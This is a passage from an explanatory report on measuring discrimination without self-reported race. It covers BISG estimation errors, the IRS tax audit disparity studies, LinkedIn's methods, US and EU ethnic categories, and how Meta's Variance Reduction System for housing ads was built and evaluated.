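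Thresholds add further error because people who live where their group is common may fare differently from members of the same group elsewhere. Chen and colleagues give the example of a rich neighbourhood that is 70% advantaged group and a poor one that is 70% disadvantaged group. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true gap in approval rates is 40 points, but a 50% threshold gives 100. In their second example, the lender slightly favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood. The true gap is ten points, but the threshold gives 46, fractional counting gives 18.4 and regression gives an impossible 115.

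The CFPB used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with the car lender Ally Bank in 2013. Critics objected, partly because other researchers had found that BISG exaggerated disparities. To find out why it did, Chen and colleagues examined about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which lenders had recorded applicants' race. The public files omit surnames, so the researchers estimated race from location alone.

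Thresholds overstated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while fractional counting understated them. Thresholds overstated the gaps mainly because they labeled Black and Hispanic applicants who lived where their group was common but missed many who lived elsewhere and had higher approval rates. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the error and raised the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%. The researchers warn against concluding that a low threshold is safe, since its error was smaller only because two opposite errors happened to offset each other.

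### How wide the range can be

Kallus and colleagues asked which disparities are possible if an auditor assumes nothing about how people with the same surname and area are treated. They proved that no amount of data can settle on a single figure unless the surname and area perfectly predict either a person's group or the outcome. They also calculated the exact range. In an area *z*, the share of people who both belong to group *j* and get the good result must lie between

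$$\max\{0,\; \Pr(G_j \mid z) + \Pr(Y \mid z) - 1\} \quad\text{and}\quad \min\{\Pr(G_j \mid z),\; \Pr(Y \mid z)\},$$

where Pr(*G*ⱼ | *z*) is the group's share of the area and Pr(*Y* | *z*) is the area's acceptance rate.

Area A has 80 guests from group 1, and hosts there refused 36 guests. If all 36 belonged to group 1, hosts accepted 44 of its members, which is the minimum; the maximum is 64. In area B, hosts could have accepted from none to all 20 of group 1's members. Group 1's acceptance rate across both areas is therefore between 44% and 84%. Hosts accepted 140 guests in all, so group 2's rate is between 56% and 96%, and it is highest when group 1's is lowest. Group 2's rate could be as much as 52 points higher than group 1's or as much as 28 points lower.

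The range is narrower when the available data predict race well. Kallus and colleagues found fairly narrow ranges in a study of doses of the blood thinner warfarin, where genetic data predicted patients' race very well. The ranges were wide in a study of mortgages, where only location and income were available to predict race. They narrowed only slightly when the researchers assumed that people with similar incomes receive similar treatment. A platform that knows only surnames and ZIP codes is more like the mortgage study.

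The extremes of such a range are unlikely, because they require nearly every refusal in an area to fall on one group. Imana and colleagues cite a 2022 study of Uber users by Aaron Rieke and colleagues, in which disparities measured with estimates of race were sometimes too large and sometimes too small, but the estimates could still be useful for finding the direction of a disparity. To report its size, an auditor needs further evidence about how people with the same estimate fare.

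### Racial disparities in US tax audits

The US tax service, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), does not record taxpayers' race. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated it for about 148 million tax returns for 2014 from first names, surnames and small census areas. They then calculated the gap between Black and other taxpayers by both fractional counting and regression. If *D* is the true gap, *B* is 1 for a Black taxpayer and 0 for anyone else, *b* is the estimated probability of being Black and *Y* is 1 for an audit, the two methods approach

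$$D_{\text{fractional}} = D - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(Y, B \mid b)]}{\mathrm{Var}(B)}, \qquad D_{\text{regression}} = D + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(Y, b \mid B)]}{\mathrm{Var}(b)}.$$

When both covariances have the same sign, the errors have opposite signs, and the true gap lies between the two results. For tax audits, both are positive if:

- Black taxpayers face more audits than other taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black
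- within each racial group, people with a higher estimated probability of being Black face more audits.

Names and addresses probably don't capture the whole effect of race on tax audits. Black taxpayers are less likely to be married, and unmarried people who claim a tax credit for low-income workers seem to face more audits. Names may also be related to audit rates among Black taxpayers. Some research finds that Black Americans with more distinctively Black names have lower incomes, and for part of the income range, people who earn less face more audits.

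To test the conditions, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina's voter file. Both covariances were positive and very unlikely to be due to chance. Less complete matches in six other states gave similar results.

Fractional counting gave an audit rate of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. Regression gave a gap of 1.34 points. Elzayn and colleagues conclude that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of others, although it did not know anyone's race. Their results were comparable for four other tax years between 2010 and 2018, and when they estimated race from location alone. The range is wide, but even its lower end is a large disparity. The method of Kallus and colleagues, which makes no assumption about the covariances, could not have ruled out that Black taxpayers were audited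 less often than others.

The conditions did not hold for everyone. The evidence for one condition was inconclusive among people who did not claim the low-income credit. The estimated gap for this group was 0.10 to 0.18 points nationally, and in the North Carolina records the true gap was slightly larger than the regression estimate. The upper estimate may also fail for married couples who claim the credit and for people with high incomes. An auditor therefore has to check the conditions for each subgroup, and a platform can't assume that they hold for bookings or job recommendations because they held for tax audits.

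In the example with two areas, the true gap lies between 7.2 and 20 points if hosts favour group 2 over its neighbours by 0 to 20 points. If hosts in both areas favour group 1 by ten points, the true gap is 0.8 points and both methods overstate it. If they favour group 2 by 30 points, the true gap is 26.4 points and both methods understate it.

### Whom the estimates misjudge

LinkedIn tested three ways of estimating race against the self-reports of members who had answered its survey. Osoba and colleagues scored each version by cross-entropy,

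$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i,$$

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the method gave to member *i*'s own answer. A lower score is better. A member to whom the method gave an 80% chance of the right answer adds 0.22 to the sum, and one to whom it gave 10% adds 2.30.

The standard version used surname and ZIP code. Adding first names made no meaningful difference. Using first names and surnames without location slightly improved the overall score but gave worse estimates for smaller groups.

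Location matters most for groups that are concentrated in a few places and share surnames with larger groups. Suppose that 1% of people with a certain surname belong to a small group, and that members of the group are a hundred times as likely as everyone else to live in a certain area. An estimate based on surname alone would give a group member with that surname who lives there a 1% chance of belonging to the group. Adding location raises the estimate to about 50%.

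The overall score can hide such a loss because it averages over everyone. If a group makes up 1% of respondents and its score worsens by 1.0, an improvement of 0.02 for everyone else still improves the average. LinkedIn kept location for this reason. Auditors who compare methods should look at each group's score, since a fairness audit often depends on the smallest groups.

LinkedIn's test covers only members who chose to answer and doesn't include their outcomes, so it can't show whether a measured disparity is too large or too small. In a separate trial of its system, LinkedIn estimated that 23.3% of white members and 21.9% of Black members held senior roles. An earlier analysis of survey answers alone had found 34.6% and 33.4%. White members had the higher rate in both, and the gaps were similar (1.4 and 1.2 points), but the survey rates were more than 11 points higher. Osoba and colleagues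 attribute this difference to the kinds of members who answer the survey. The similar gaps are mildly reassuring, but they could be a coincidence, because selection bias may have distorted the survey's gap too.

Black people whose names or neighbourhoods are not distinctive are especially easy to miss. In the study by Elzayn and colleagues, only 4.4% of taxpayers had an estimated probability of being Black of 90% or more, while the average probability was 12.2%, so at most about 36% of Black taxpayers can have been in that range. The researchers note that the method gives a probability near 100% only to people with very distinctively Black first and last names who live in areas where almost everyone is Black. Dasanaike's 2026 test on Florida voters also found BISG less accurate for Black voters than for voters overall.

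Income can also affect accuracy. In the North Carolina records, the estimates appeared to understate the chance of being Black for people who claimed the low-income credit. In an audit of anything connected to income, the Black people who are undercounted may therefore be those who fare worst. When Elzayn and colleagues used the voter file to correct the probabilities, the national results barely changed.

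Estimates also seem to be less accurate for younger people. Badrinarayanan and colleagues suggest that the census tables may be too old, since LinkedIn's version of BISG uses figures from 2010. Recent studies have found that BISG is also likely to give inaccurate estimates for people whose surnames are missing from the census list and for women who took a husband's surname.

Census figures are also a problem for platforms because they describe an area's residents, not the people who use a site. Suppose that group 1 makes up 80% of area A's residents but only 60% of its guests on the rental platform, while the census figures for area B match its guests. If hosts respond only to a guest's group, acceptance rates of 64% in area A and 76% in area B would mean a true gap of 30 points. Regression on the census figures would still give 20 points, which would no longer be an upper limit on the true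 gap. A platform can detect this error only if it learns the race of some of its users.

### What a small sample of self-reports can add

A sample of self-reports can help even when it is too small to cover every group and product. In *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023) tested this with voter records from six Southern states that record race. They trained a model to predict who would vote in the 2016 election, then tried to measure how its predictions differed between Black and other voters. For each state they used 150,000 records, with estimated race for everyone and self-reported race for only 1,500. They used the 1,500 to check the signs of the two covariances, then calculated the fractional and regression results from all 150,000.

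In every test, the true disparity fell within the resulting range, allowing for sampling error. The same was true of the method of Kallus and colleagues, which used no self-reports, but its ranges consistently ran from about −50 to +50 points and so could not show which group did worse. The ranges based on self-reports were 3.8 times narrower on average, and up to 5.5 times narrower, and they almost always showed which group did worse. This is strong evidence for the self-report method in one setting, but the 1,500 people were a random sample, which a platform that relies on volunteers will not have.

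To check the covariances, an auditor needs each sampled person's self-reported group, estimated probability and outcome. The sample must also include people from different groups who have similar estimated probabilities. If everyone sampled from area A belonged to group 1, the auditor could not tell whether hosts treat that area's groups differently.

Suppose each of the two areas has 100,000 guests instead of 100, and the platform learns which group each of 750 randomly chosen guests per area belongs to. The auditor would expect a 20-point difference between neighbours of different groups if hosts respond only to group, and no difference if they respond only to area. The standard error would be about three points, so the auditor could easily tell the two cases apart. Adding 0.64 times the measured difference to 7.2 would then estimate the true gap with a standard error of about 1.9 points.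 The standard error would be about 2.3 points using the self-reports alone, so most of the information comes from the sample when it is truly random.

Measuring smaller disparities and rarer outcomes takes far more self-reports. On the rental platform with a three-point gap, where a tenth of guests belong to group B, 1,500 random self-reports would include about 150 from that group. The standard error of the gap would be about 2.4 points, and the sample would probably be too small to determine the sign of either covariance. A sample of 1,500 tax returns would include only about eight audits. Elzayn and colleagues could check their conditions for tax audits because the voter file gave them millions of matches.

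Even if unsuccessful guests in a voluntary sample answer less often than successful ones, a comparison of neighbours will still show which group hosts favour, as long as the drop in response is proportionally the same in both groups. If unsuccessful guests in group B are especially reluctant to answer, the comparison can show the wrong group as favoured, and the true gap may lie outside the auditor's estimated range. A platform could guard against this by drawing a small random sample and persuading nearly everyone in it to answer, instead of inviting millions of users and relying on the few who reply.

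## Whether the categories fit the people counted

Even if every user answered a survey, an audit could go wrong because the survey offered the wrong categories. The auditor averages the results of everyone in a category, and that average can hide large differences between them.

### The US federal categories

Most American audits borrow their categories from the White House budget office, which sets them for the census and other federal forms. Platforms don't have to follow this scheme, but Osoba and colleagues explain that LinkedIn uses a six-category version because it is the most widespread in American government and academic work.

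The 1977 version of Statistical Policy Directive No. 15 had four races (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White) and treated Hispanic origin separately. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026), people of mixed ancestry belonged in the category that matched how their community recognized them. A 1997 revision made people's own answers the preferred source and put Asians and Pacific Islanders in separate categories. Since the 2000 census, Americans have been able to choose more than one race.

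Until 2024 the White category included people with origins in the Middle East and North Africa. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Arab Americans and others had campaigned for their own box for more than three decades, and that research suggests many of them do not see themselves as white. Suppose that 300 of the 9,000 booking requests from group A on the hypothetical rental platform come from people of Middle Eastern descent, and that hosts accept 84% of these and 94% of the rest. Group A's overall acceptance rate is then 93.7%. An auditor who compares this with group B's 91% finds a gap of 2.7 points but misses the ten-point gap inside group A. BISG doesn't help, because the census tables it normally uses have no Middle Eastern category either.

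Multiracial people are also hard to classify. LinkedIn puts them in a single category, "Multiple", so a member with Black and white parents is grouped with one whose parents are Asian and Native American. An auditor can instead count people in every group they choose, but then the groups overlap, which tends to shrink the measured gaps between them. The number of people counted as multiracial also depends on how the question is asked and how written answers are coded. The 2020 census counted 33.8 million people of more than one race, up from 9 million in 2010, and the Census Bureau attributed the rise partly to changes in both.

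### The 2024 revision and the 2030 census

The Office of Management and Budget's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) replaced the two questions on race and Hispanic origin with one: "What is your race and/or ethnicity?" People can choose one or more of seven categories, including new ones for Hispanic or Latino and for Middle Eastern or North African. Agencies must normally also collect detailed origins, such as Haitian or Lebanese.

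The main reason for combining the race and ethnicity questions was that separate questions no longer worked for many Latinos. In the 2020 census, 43.5% of people who identified as Hispanic either gave no race or were counted only as "Some Other Race". In a 2015 test with a sample of 1.2 million homes, a combined question greatly reduced the use of that label.

Critics feared that Black Latinos would tick only the Hispanic box. The 2015 test found no significant difference in their numbers between the two formats. But in later interviews, about half of the Afro-Latino participants chose only "Hispanic or Latino", although they had chosen both that and "Black" during recruitment. A platform that used the new question could therefore miss some users whom hosts treat as Black.

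The 2024 standards are still in effect, but agencies now have until 28 September 2029 to change their existing forms. The Trump administration began a new review of the standards in 2025, and in May 2026 the Census Bureau dropped its plan to use the new question in the 2027 American Community Survey, its largest survey. In September the administration proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the 2030 census (Michigan Public, *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*, 2026). Its stated reason was that the census "should be colorblind" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The plan must reach Congress, which has final authority over the census, by April 2027. The dispute was still intensifying in November (Contreras, *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*, 2026).

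The outcome matters to platforms because BISG relies on the census. According to Axios' *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* (2026), the proposal would leave the race questions in the American Community Survey. That survey could supply newer figures for areas, but it samples only some homes and would probably include too few people with rare surnames to replace the surname list. Auditors would have to keep using the 2020 figures as they aged.

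### Why the EU has no shared scheme

The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 forbids discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin but defines neither term. Each country collects the data that its own history has made important or acceptable to ask about.

Germany has long counted people with a "migration background", meaning that they or at least one of their parents were not German citizens at birth. The daughter of an Austrian immigrant has a migration background, but a Black German whose parents were both born German citizens does not, although employers may be more likely to discriminate against the Black German. French surveys that ask where people's parents were born have the same weakness. Ireland does ask about ethnicity in its census and has a box for Irish Travellers, a minority that few other countries would list.

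Romania's census records ethnicity, but many Roma seem unwilling to declare it. The 2021 census counted about 570,000 Roma, while the Council of Europe has estimated that about 1.85 million live in the country. If the estimate is right, an auditor who relied on the census would undercount Roma by about two thirds.

A job site operating across the EU could use one broad "ethnic minority" category, but that would group Roma in Romania with Turkish Germans and Black French people, who face different prejudices. Using separate categories for each country would make it hard to compare countries. Asking everyone about their parents' birthplaces, their religion, and whether they are Roma or of African descent would solve both problems, but the company would have to justify each question under EU privacy law, and the longer form would probably put more people off.

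### Own identity and perceived race

Hosts see a guest's name and often a photograph in a booking request, and react to the race these suggest. Suppose hosts accept 94% of guests they think are white and 91% of guests they think are Black, and that they think one in five guests who identify as Black is white. If the auditor sorts guests by their own answers, Black guests' acceptance rate is 91.6% and the gap is 2.4 points, compared with 3 points if the auditor sorts them by the race hosts perceive. Airbnb's Project Lighthouse measures perceived race for this reason.

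Other harms don't depend on anyone's perception. Suppose a job site's software ranks graduates of certain expensive universities higher and doesn't use photographs. An applicant whose Black family could not afford those universities ranks lower even if strangers would take her for white. An auditor using perceived race would count her as white and include her low ranking in the white average. To find out whether the software disadvantages Black applicants, the auditor needs applicants to report their own race.

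Andrus and Villeneuve similarly consider labels assigned by other people less accurate than self-reports in general, but suitable for small, high-quality datasets when the suspected discrimination is based on appearance. Most members of the public who commented on the federal revision opposed letting anyone report race on another person's behalf, but some pointed out that observed race measures something different and can reveal discrimination.

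Perceived race also depends on who is looking. A labeller in Miami might see a guest as white while a host in Minnesota would see the same guest as Latino, and the audit needs to measure the host's perception. Some surveys ask people how strangers on the street would classify them, a method that Pew Research Center's *Counting Race* lists among the alternatives to the census question. A platform investigating both hosts and software could ask people how they identify and how others usually see them. Bogen advises practitioners to keep the two clearly separate in their data. BISG estimates are closer to how people identify themselves, because the census tables contain mostly self-reports.

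### Sexual orientation

*Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (Tomasev, McKee and colleagues, 2021) argues that sexual orientation and gender identity do not fit the usual assumption in fairness research that the trait in question has been recorded. Many forms never ask about them. Where forms do ask, people may have good reason not to answer, since police in some countries use dating apps to entrap gay users. Orientation can also change over time and between social settings, so the researchers think some of what an auditor wants to know may be impossible to measure.

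Even honest answers about sexual orientation are hard to use because they can go out of date. A member who ticked "straight" at 22 and came out at 30 stays in the wrong group unless the platform asks again. Official figures are little help in checking whether a survey is representative. The 2020 US census recorded same-sex couples who lived together, but that leaves out single people and does not identify bisexual people with an opposite-sex partner. A September 2026 proposal would ban a question about orientation from the census.

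Tomasev and colleagues are wary of using predictions to fill in missing data. In 2017, Stanford researchers trained a model on 35,326 facial images to predict people's sexual orientation and reported high accuracy, though critics found serious flaws in the study. A model that used people's online behaviour might be more accurate and therefore more dangerous. Hospitals face the same risk with software that searches clinical notes for gay patients in order to check the quality of their care, because it may identify people who never told their doctors.

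The researchers instead suggest methods that do not need group labels. Some protect whichever users a system serves worst, as Hashimoto and colleagues' method does. Another, called individual fairness, requires a system to treat similar people similarly. If *M*(*x*) and *M*(*y*) are the scores a system gives two people, and *d*(*x*, *y*) measures how much they differ in ways relevant to the decision, the rule is

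$$|M(x) - M(y)| \le d(x,y).$$

Under individual fairness, two equally qualified job applicants should get nearly the same score even if one has volunteered for a gay rights group. The difficulty is choosing *d*, the measure of how much two applicants differ. If *d* counts that volunteering as less relevant experience than volunteering for a sports club, the rule permits the bias it is meant to prevent. A related idea, counterfactual fairness, requires that a decision would have been the same if the person's orientation had been different. Checking this requires a model of how orientation affects everything else in the person's record, which few developers have.

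Tomasev and colleagues also recommend examining which inputs drive a system's decisions and involving more queer people in its design. Their paper reviews cases and sets out a research agenda, so it does not test whether these methods work for gay users. None of the methods would measure the size of a platform's disparity. A paired test would be more direct. The paper cites an experiment in which people gave significantly lower scores to résumés containing items associated with being queer than to the same résumés without them. A job site could test its screening software this way without knowing anyone's orientation, although the test would detect only discrimination triggered by such visible signs.

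### Religion

Religion is missing from most American records, including the census. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 46% of US adults thought federal surveys should ask about race, and fewer supported asking about religion. Tomasev and colleagues list religion among the traits that auditors usually cannot observe, and note that members of persecuted faiths need privacy for their safety.

When religion is recorded, it is hard to separate from ethnicity. A host who rejects a guest called Mohammed may be reacting to his supposed faith, his supposed Arab descent or both, and the guest may be an atheist. The same host would have no reason to think a guest called Emily Clark was Muslim, even if she had converted to Islam, until she arrived in a headscarf. Auditors who test responses to names therefore need data on which religion a name suggests, while those who check whether a job site respects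 religious holidays need data on what people practise.

Racial categories are a poor substitute for religious ones. American Muslims may be Black, South Asian, Arab or white, so an audit by race spreads any disparity against Muslims across several groups and makes it look small in each. Many Arab Americans are Christian, so the new Middle Eastern category will not identify Muslims either. British courts treat Sikhs and Jews, but not Muslims, as ethnic groups as well as religious ones.

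### Merging small groups

More detailed categories create smaller groups, which auditors often merge. LinkedIn put Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one "historically marginalized" class for its search test because the test compared pairs of groups and needed enough examples of each pair. Reducing six groups to two cuts the number of pairs from 15 to one. Osoba and colleagues argue that merging gave the test more statistical power and still answered a meaningful question: whether the system disadvantages groups that have faced disadvantage in the past.

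But a merged class can hide opposite disparities. Suppose the 1,000 requests in group B on the rental platform come equally from two smaller groups, C and D.

| Group | Requests | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Gap from group A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 8,460 | 94% | |
| C | 500 | 455 | 91% | 3 points lower |
| D | 500 | 485 | 97% | 3 points higher |
| C and D merged | 1,000 | 940 | 94% | None |

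Hosts refuse group C three times as often as group D, yet the merged class looks exactly like group A. In general, if *w*ₖ is the share of the merged class's requests that come from group *k*, and *D*ₖ is that group's gap, the merged gap is

$$D_{\text{merged}} = \sum_k w_k D_k.$$

The merged gap can also change when nobody's treatment has changed. If group C makes 70% of the merged class's requests the next year, the class's acceptance rate falls to 92.8% and a gap of 1.2 points appears. Very small groups hardly affect the result. If a group makes 20 of the 1,000 requests and hosts refuse 40% of them but treat the rest of the class like group A, the merged gap is only about 0.7 points. Native American members could be in this position in LinkedIn's test, so its reassuring result is weak evidence about how they were treated.

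Keeping small groups separate requires a lot of data. For a group that makes 1% of requests, an auditor would need about 72,000 requests for which the guest's group is known to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-percentage-point gap. A platform can reach that number by adding up its totals over many months, but the people affected then have to wait longer.

Privacy rules, such as LinkedIn's minimum number of people per measurement, also make it harder to report small groups separately. Federal agencies must withhold detailed figures that would endanger people's privacy. Hiding one small group's figure is often not enough. If a platform publishes the total number of refused requests and the number for every group except one, anyone can find the missing figure by subtraction. The platform then has to hide a second group's figure or merge the small group with another.

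The same problem affects combinations of traits, such as race and sex. Suppose a platform has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Hosts accept 92% of Black men and of white women, and 96% of Black women and of white men. The acceptance rate is 94% for each race and for each sex, so separate audits of race and sex would find no disparity, even though hosts refuse Black men twice as often as Black women.

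Tomasev and colleagues describe a model meant to find patients who would benefit from drugs that prevent HIV. It correctly identified 38.6% of future cases overall, including 46.4% of those among men but none of those among women. They also cite research finding that US laws against employment discrimination raised gay men's hourly wages by an average of 2.7% but lowered lesbian women's employment by 1.7%. Combining gay men and lesbian women in a single category could have hidden that difference.

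### What rough categories can show

Defenders of the usual categories reply that these categories are good enough to reveal large disparities, which would go unmeasured if researchers waited for perfect ones. The study of tax audits by Elzayn and colleagues, for example, divided Americans only into Black and non-Black but still found a large gap.

The arithmetic partly supports this reply. Errors unrelated to how people fare shrink a measured gap but do not create one, as with the mislabelled voters in ad audits. If a tenth of the people in each of two categories really belong in the other, a ten-point gap appears as eight points. Merging categories is riskier because it can hide a gap completely, as with groups C and D.

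### Letting people help to set the categories

Many critics want the people in the data to help choose the categories, and Bogen recommends designing data collection with the affected communities. The largest recent attempt to do this was the federal revision, for which the Office of Management and Budget received more than 20,000 comments and the officials who drafted the new standards held 94 listening sessions. Nearly everyone who commented on a Middle Eastern category supported it, and the government adopted it.

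During the consultation, several commenters wanted the new category to include Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese people, but in the 2015 test most respondents from those groups did not choose it. Many people asked for a way to identify descendants of people enslaved in the United States. They disagreed about the name, some civil rights groups opposed the idea, and the government left the question for further research. Some commenters asked for a box for people who did not want to identify themselves, but the government refused because it wanted more complete data.

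The experts had proposed adding the note "you may report more than one group" to encourage people to choose several categories. In a later test, considerably fewer people did so when the form included the note, and the government dropped it. A platform that consults its users would also need to test the resulting form, since the people who respond to a consultation may answer differently from everyone else.

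In Germany, Black organisations designed their own survey, the Afrozensus, because official statistics did not count Black residents. About 6,000 people took part in 2020. The survey recorded in detail the discrimination they reported, but they were volunteers, and nobody could link their answers to a platform's decisions.

No platform appears to have published an audit in which users set the categories, so it is unclear whether letting them do so would change the measured disparities or persuade more people to answer. Some users might object to being asked at all. In Pew's survey, 37% of Black adults said the federal government should not ask about race. Among those who opposed the question, 18% of Black adults and 7% of white adults worried that the data would lead to bias or discrimination.

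## Whether measuring leads to remedy

Collecting or estimating people's race is hard to justify if nothing changes after the audit. The fullest public evidence of what happens after an audit is about Meta, which built a system to correct the way it delivers housing ads. Court papers describe what the company agreed to do, an outside reviewer checked its figures, and academics tested the system with their own ads.

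### From complaint to settlement

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica revealed that advertisers could stop African Americans from seeing housing ads on Facebook. Facebook promised to catch discriminatory ads, but a year later reporters found that advertisers could still exclude African Americans, Muslims and people interested in wheelchair ramps. On 13 August 2018 a senior official at the US housing department filed a formal complaint about the targeting and delivery of housing ads, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*.

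Facebook's separate 2019 settlement with civil rights groups mainly restricted inputs, such as the traits advertisers could choose. The Lookalike tool's audiences remained skewed, as the test with a list of women showed.

The housing department concluded that Meta had broken the Fair Housing Act, and the Justice Department sued the company on 21 June 2022. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* lists three allegations:

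- Meta encouraged advertisers to choose audiences for housing ads by race, sex and other protected traits.
- Its Lookalike tool considered such traits when it looked for similar users.
- Its delivery algorithms relied partly on protected traits to decide who in the chosen audience would see an ad.

The government alleged both intentional discrimination and disparate impact. Meta denied wrongdoing and disputed that the Act applied to its conduct, but settled to avoid litigation.

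Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum but a trivial sum for a company of its size. The more important terms required it to stop using the Lookalike tool for housing ads, remove targeting options related to protected traits, and build a new delivery system by the end of 2022. If the government judged the system inadequate, the settlement would end and the lawsuit would continue.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

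Meta (2023) developed the Variance Reduction System (VRS) over more than a year of work with the two government departments. The system compares an ad's eligible audience with its actual audience. The eligible audience is the users who fit the advertiser's criteria and have seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days. The actual audience is the eligible users who saw the ad.

The comparison uses impressions, each of which is one showing of an ad to one person. For a group *g*, the eligible ratio *E* is the group's share of all the ad impressions that the eligible audience received in the past 30 days. The delivery ratio *D* is the group's share of impressions of the ad itself. The variance is

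$$V = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |E_g - D_g|.$$

This is not the variance of ordinary statistics. It is the share of the ad's impressions that would have to move between groups for the two audiences to match. A hypothetical apartment ad might have these figures:

| Group | Eligible ratio | Delivery ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | 12% | 8 points |
| Hispanic | 20% | 18% | 2 points |
| White | 50% | 62% | 12 points |
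| Other | 10% | 8% | 2 points |

The differences add up to 24 points, so the variance is 12%. Meta calculates variance separately for sex, using what users have told it, and for race, using BISG with a 50% threshold.

To reduce the variance, the system changes how much the ad bids for each viewer. Whenever Meta has space for an ad, it holds an automatic auction and gives each competing ad a score:

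$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality score}.$$

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the viewer will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Suppose the apartment ad has a bid of 2, an action rate of 0.03 and a quality score of 0.01. Its total value is 0.07, so it loses to a rival ad with a total value of 0.08. If the VRS multiplies the bid by 1.5, the apartment ad's total value rises to 0.10 and it wins.

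A machine-learning model decides whether to raise or lower the bid. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, the model receives the latest variance figures and a numerical summary of the viewer, but not the viewer's race or sex. The summary must still contain information related to those traits, or the model could not shift delivery between groups.

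The settlement sets targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is at or below a limit. In a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) listed targets that rose during 2023. For ads with at least 300 impressions, the share with a variance of 10% or less by estimated race had to reach 69.7% by April, 74.0% by August and 80.1% by December.

### What the outside reviewer could check

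Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, a consultancy called Guidehouse, with the government's consent. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024 and gives these results for ads with at least 300 impressions:

| Trait | Variance limit | Coverage required | Coverage achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated race | 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race | 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |
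| Sex | 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex | 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |

Meta met every target, including the separate targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions. About one housing ad in six still had a variance above 10% by estimated race.

Guidehouse calculated these percentages from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, and its results matched Meta's exactly. This is good evidence that Meta did the final arithmetic correctly, but not that the totals were right. Guidehouse had no individual-level data from the period, so it created synthetic users and ads to test the earlier steps.

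The results for race depended on the BISG threshold. In the synthetic data, raising it from 50% to 60% increased the share of ads within 10% variance from 78.1% to 80.5%, but reduced the share within 5% from 53.5% to 52.2%. Guidehouse accepted Meta's 50% threshold because it is common practice. Both changes were smaller than the margins by which Meta met its targets, although real ads might respond differently.

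A more serious problem is that Guidehouse compared one set of estimates with another rather than with people's own answers. Labelling errors as large as those in the sample of North Carolina voters can hide about two thirds of a gap, so an ad over the 5% limit could appear to be well within it.

Meta also adds random noise to the race totals to protect users' privacy. When it processed the same synthetic data 30 times, the measured variance of one ad ranged from 3.1% to 14.1%. Noise can therefore make the figure for a single landlord's ad unreliable, but it matters little for the overall result, since it raised average coverage across all the synthetic ads by only about 0.6 points.

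Some impressions were missing from the race totals, for instance because Meta did not know where a user lived. Guidehouse looked for ads whose totals by race and by sex differed by more than 20%, and counted them all as failures. This lowered the share of ads within 10% variance by race only from 83.8% to 83.0%, so the missing impressions could not have caused Meta to miss its target.

### What the targets leave out

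The external evaluation, by researchers at Princeton and the University of Southern California, identified three weaknesses in the settlement's terms. One is that the terms require counting impressions instead of people. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, an advertiser could show a job ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, and the variance would be zero. The researchers recommend counting the different people reached.

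The terms also allow a platform to apply the system selectively. An ad with a million impressions counts the same as one with a thousand, so the company could leave its biggest campaigns uncorrected and still meet its targets. To estimate the possible effect, the researchers examined about 33,000 political ads from 2024, because Meta publishes their budgets and audience sizes. The largest 19% of ads, which a platform could ignore under an 81% coverage target, received 78.9% of all impressions.

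The researchers did not find that Meta had done this. In Guidehouse's figures, ads with more than 1,000 impressions had slightly higher coverage than the full set, 85.5% compared with 83.8% for race at the 10% limit. That is mildly reassuring, but it is little evidence about the very largest campaigns. Guidehouse could settle the question by comparing the sizes of the ads that pass and fail.

A platform can still meet the targets by levelling down, that is, by reducing the better-served group's access without improving anyone else's. Suppose two groups make up equal shares of the eligible audience, and an ad gets 600 impressions in group A and 400 in group B. Cutting group A's impressions to 400 brings the variance to zero, but group B gains nothing.

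The formula also does little to protect small groups. If Black users have an eligible ratio of 5%, an ad that none of them sees can have a variance of exactly 5% and pass the stricter limit. In an area with few Black residents, a landlord's ad could therefore reach none of them and still count as a success.

### Testing the system with real ads

Meta requires advertisers to declare housing ads, so the researchers could not run one without the VRS. Instead, they used six ads for other things (a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service) and declared one copy of each as a housing ad, which switched the VRS on.

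Each copy ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20. As in the earlier voter-file audits, location revealed viewers' race. Each audience had 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. The researchers tested all six ads for race and for sex on three audiences, making 36 pairs.

Without the VRS, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 tests without the system, so there was less to correct.

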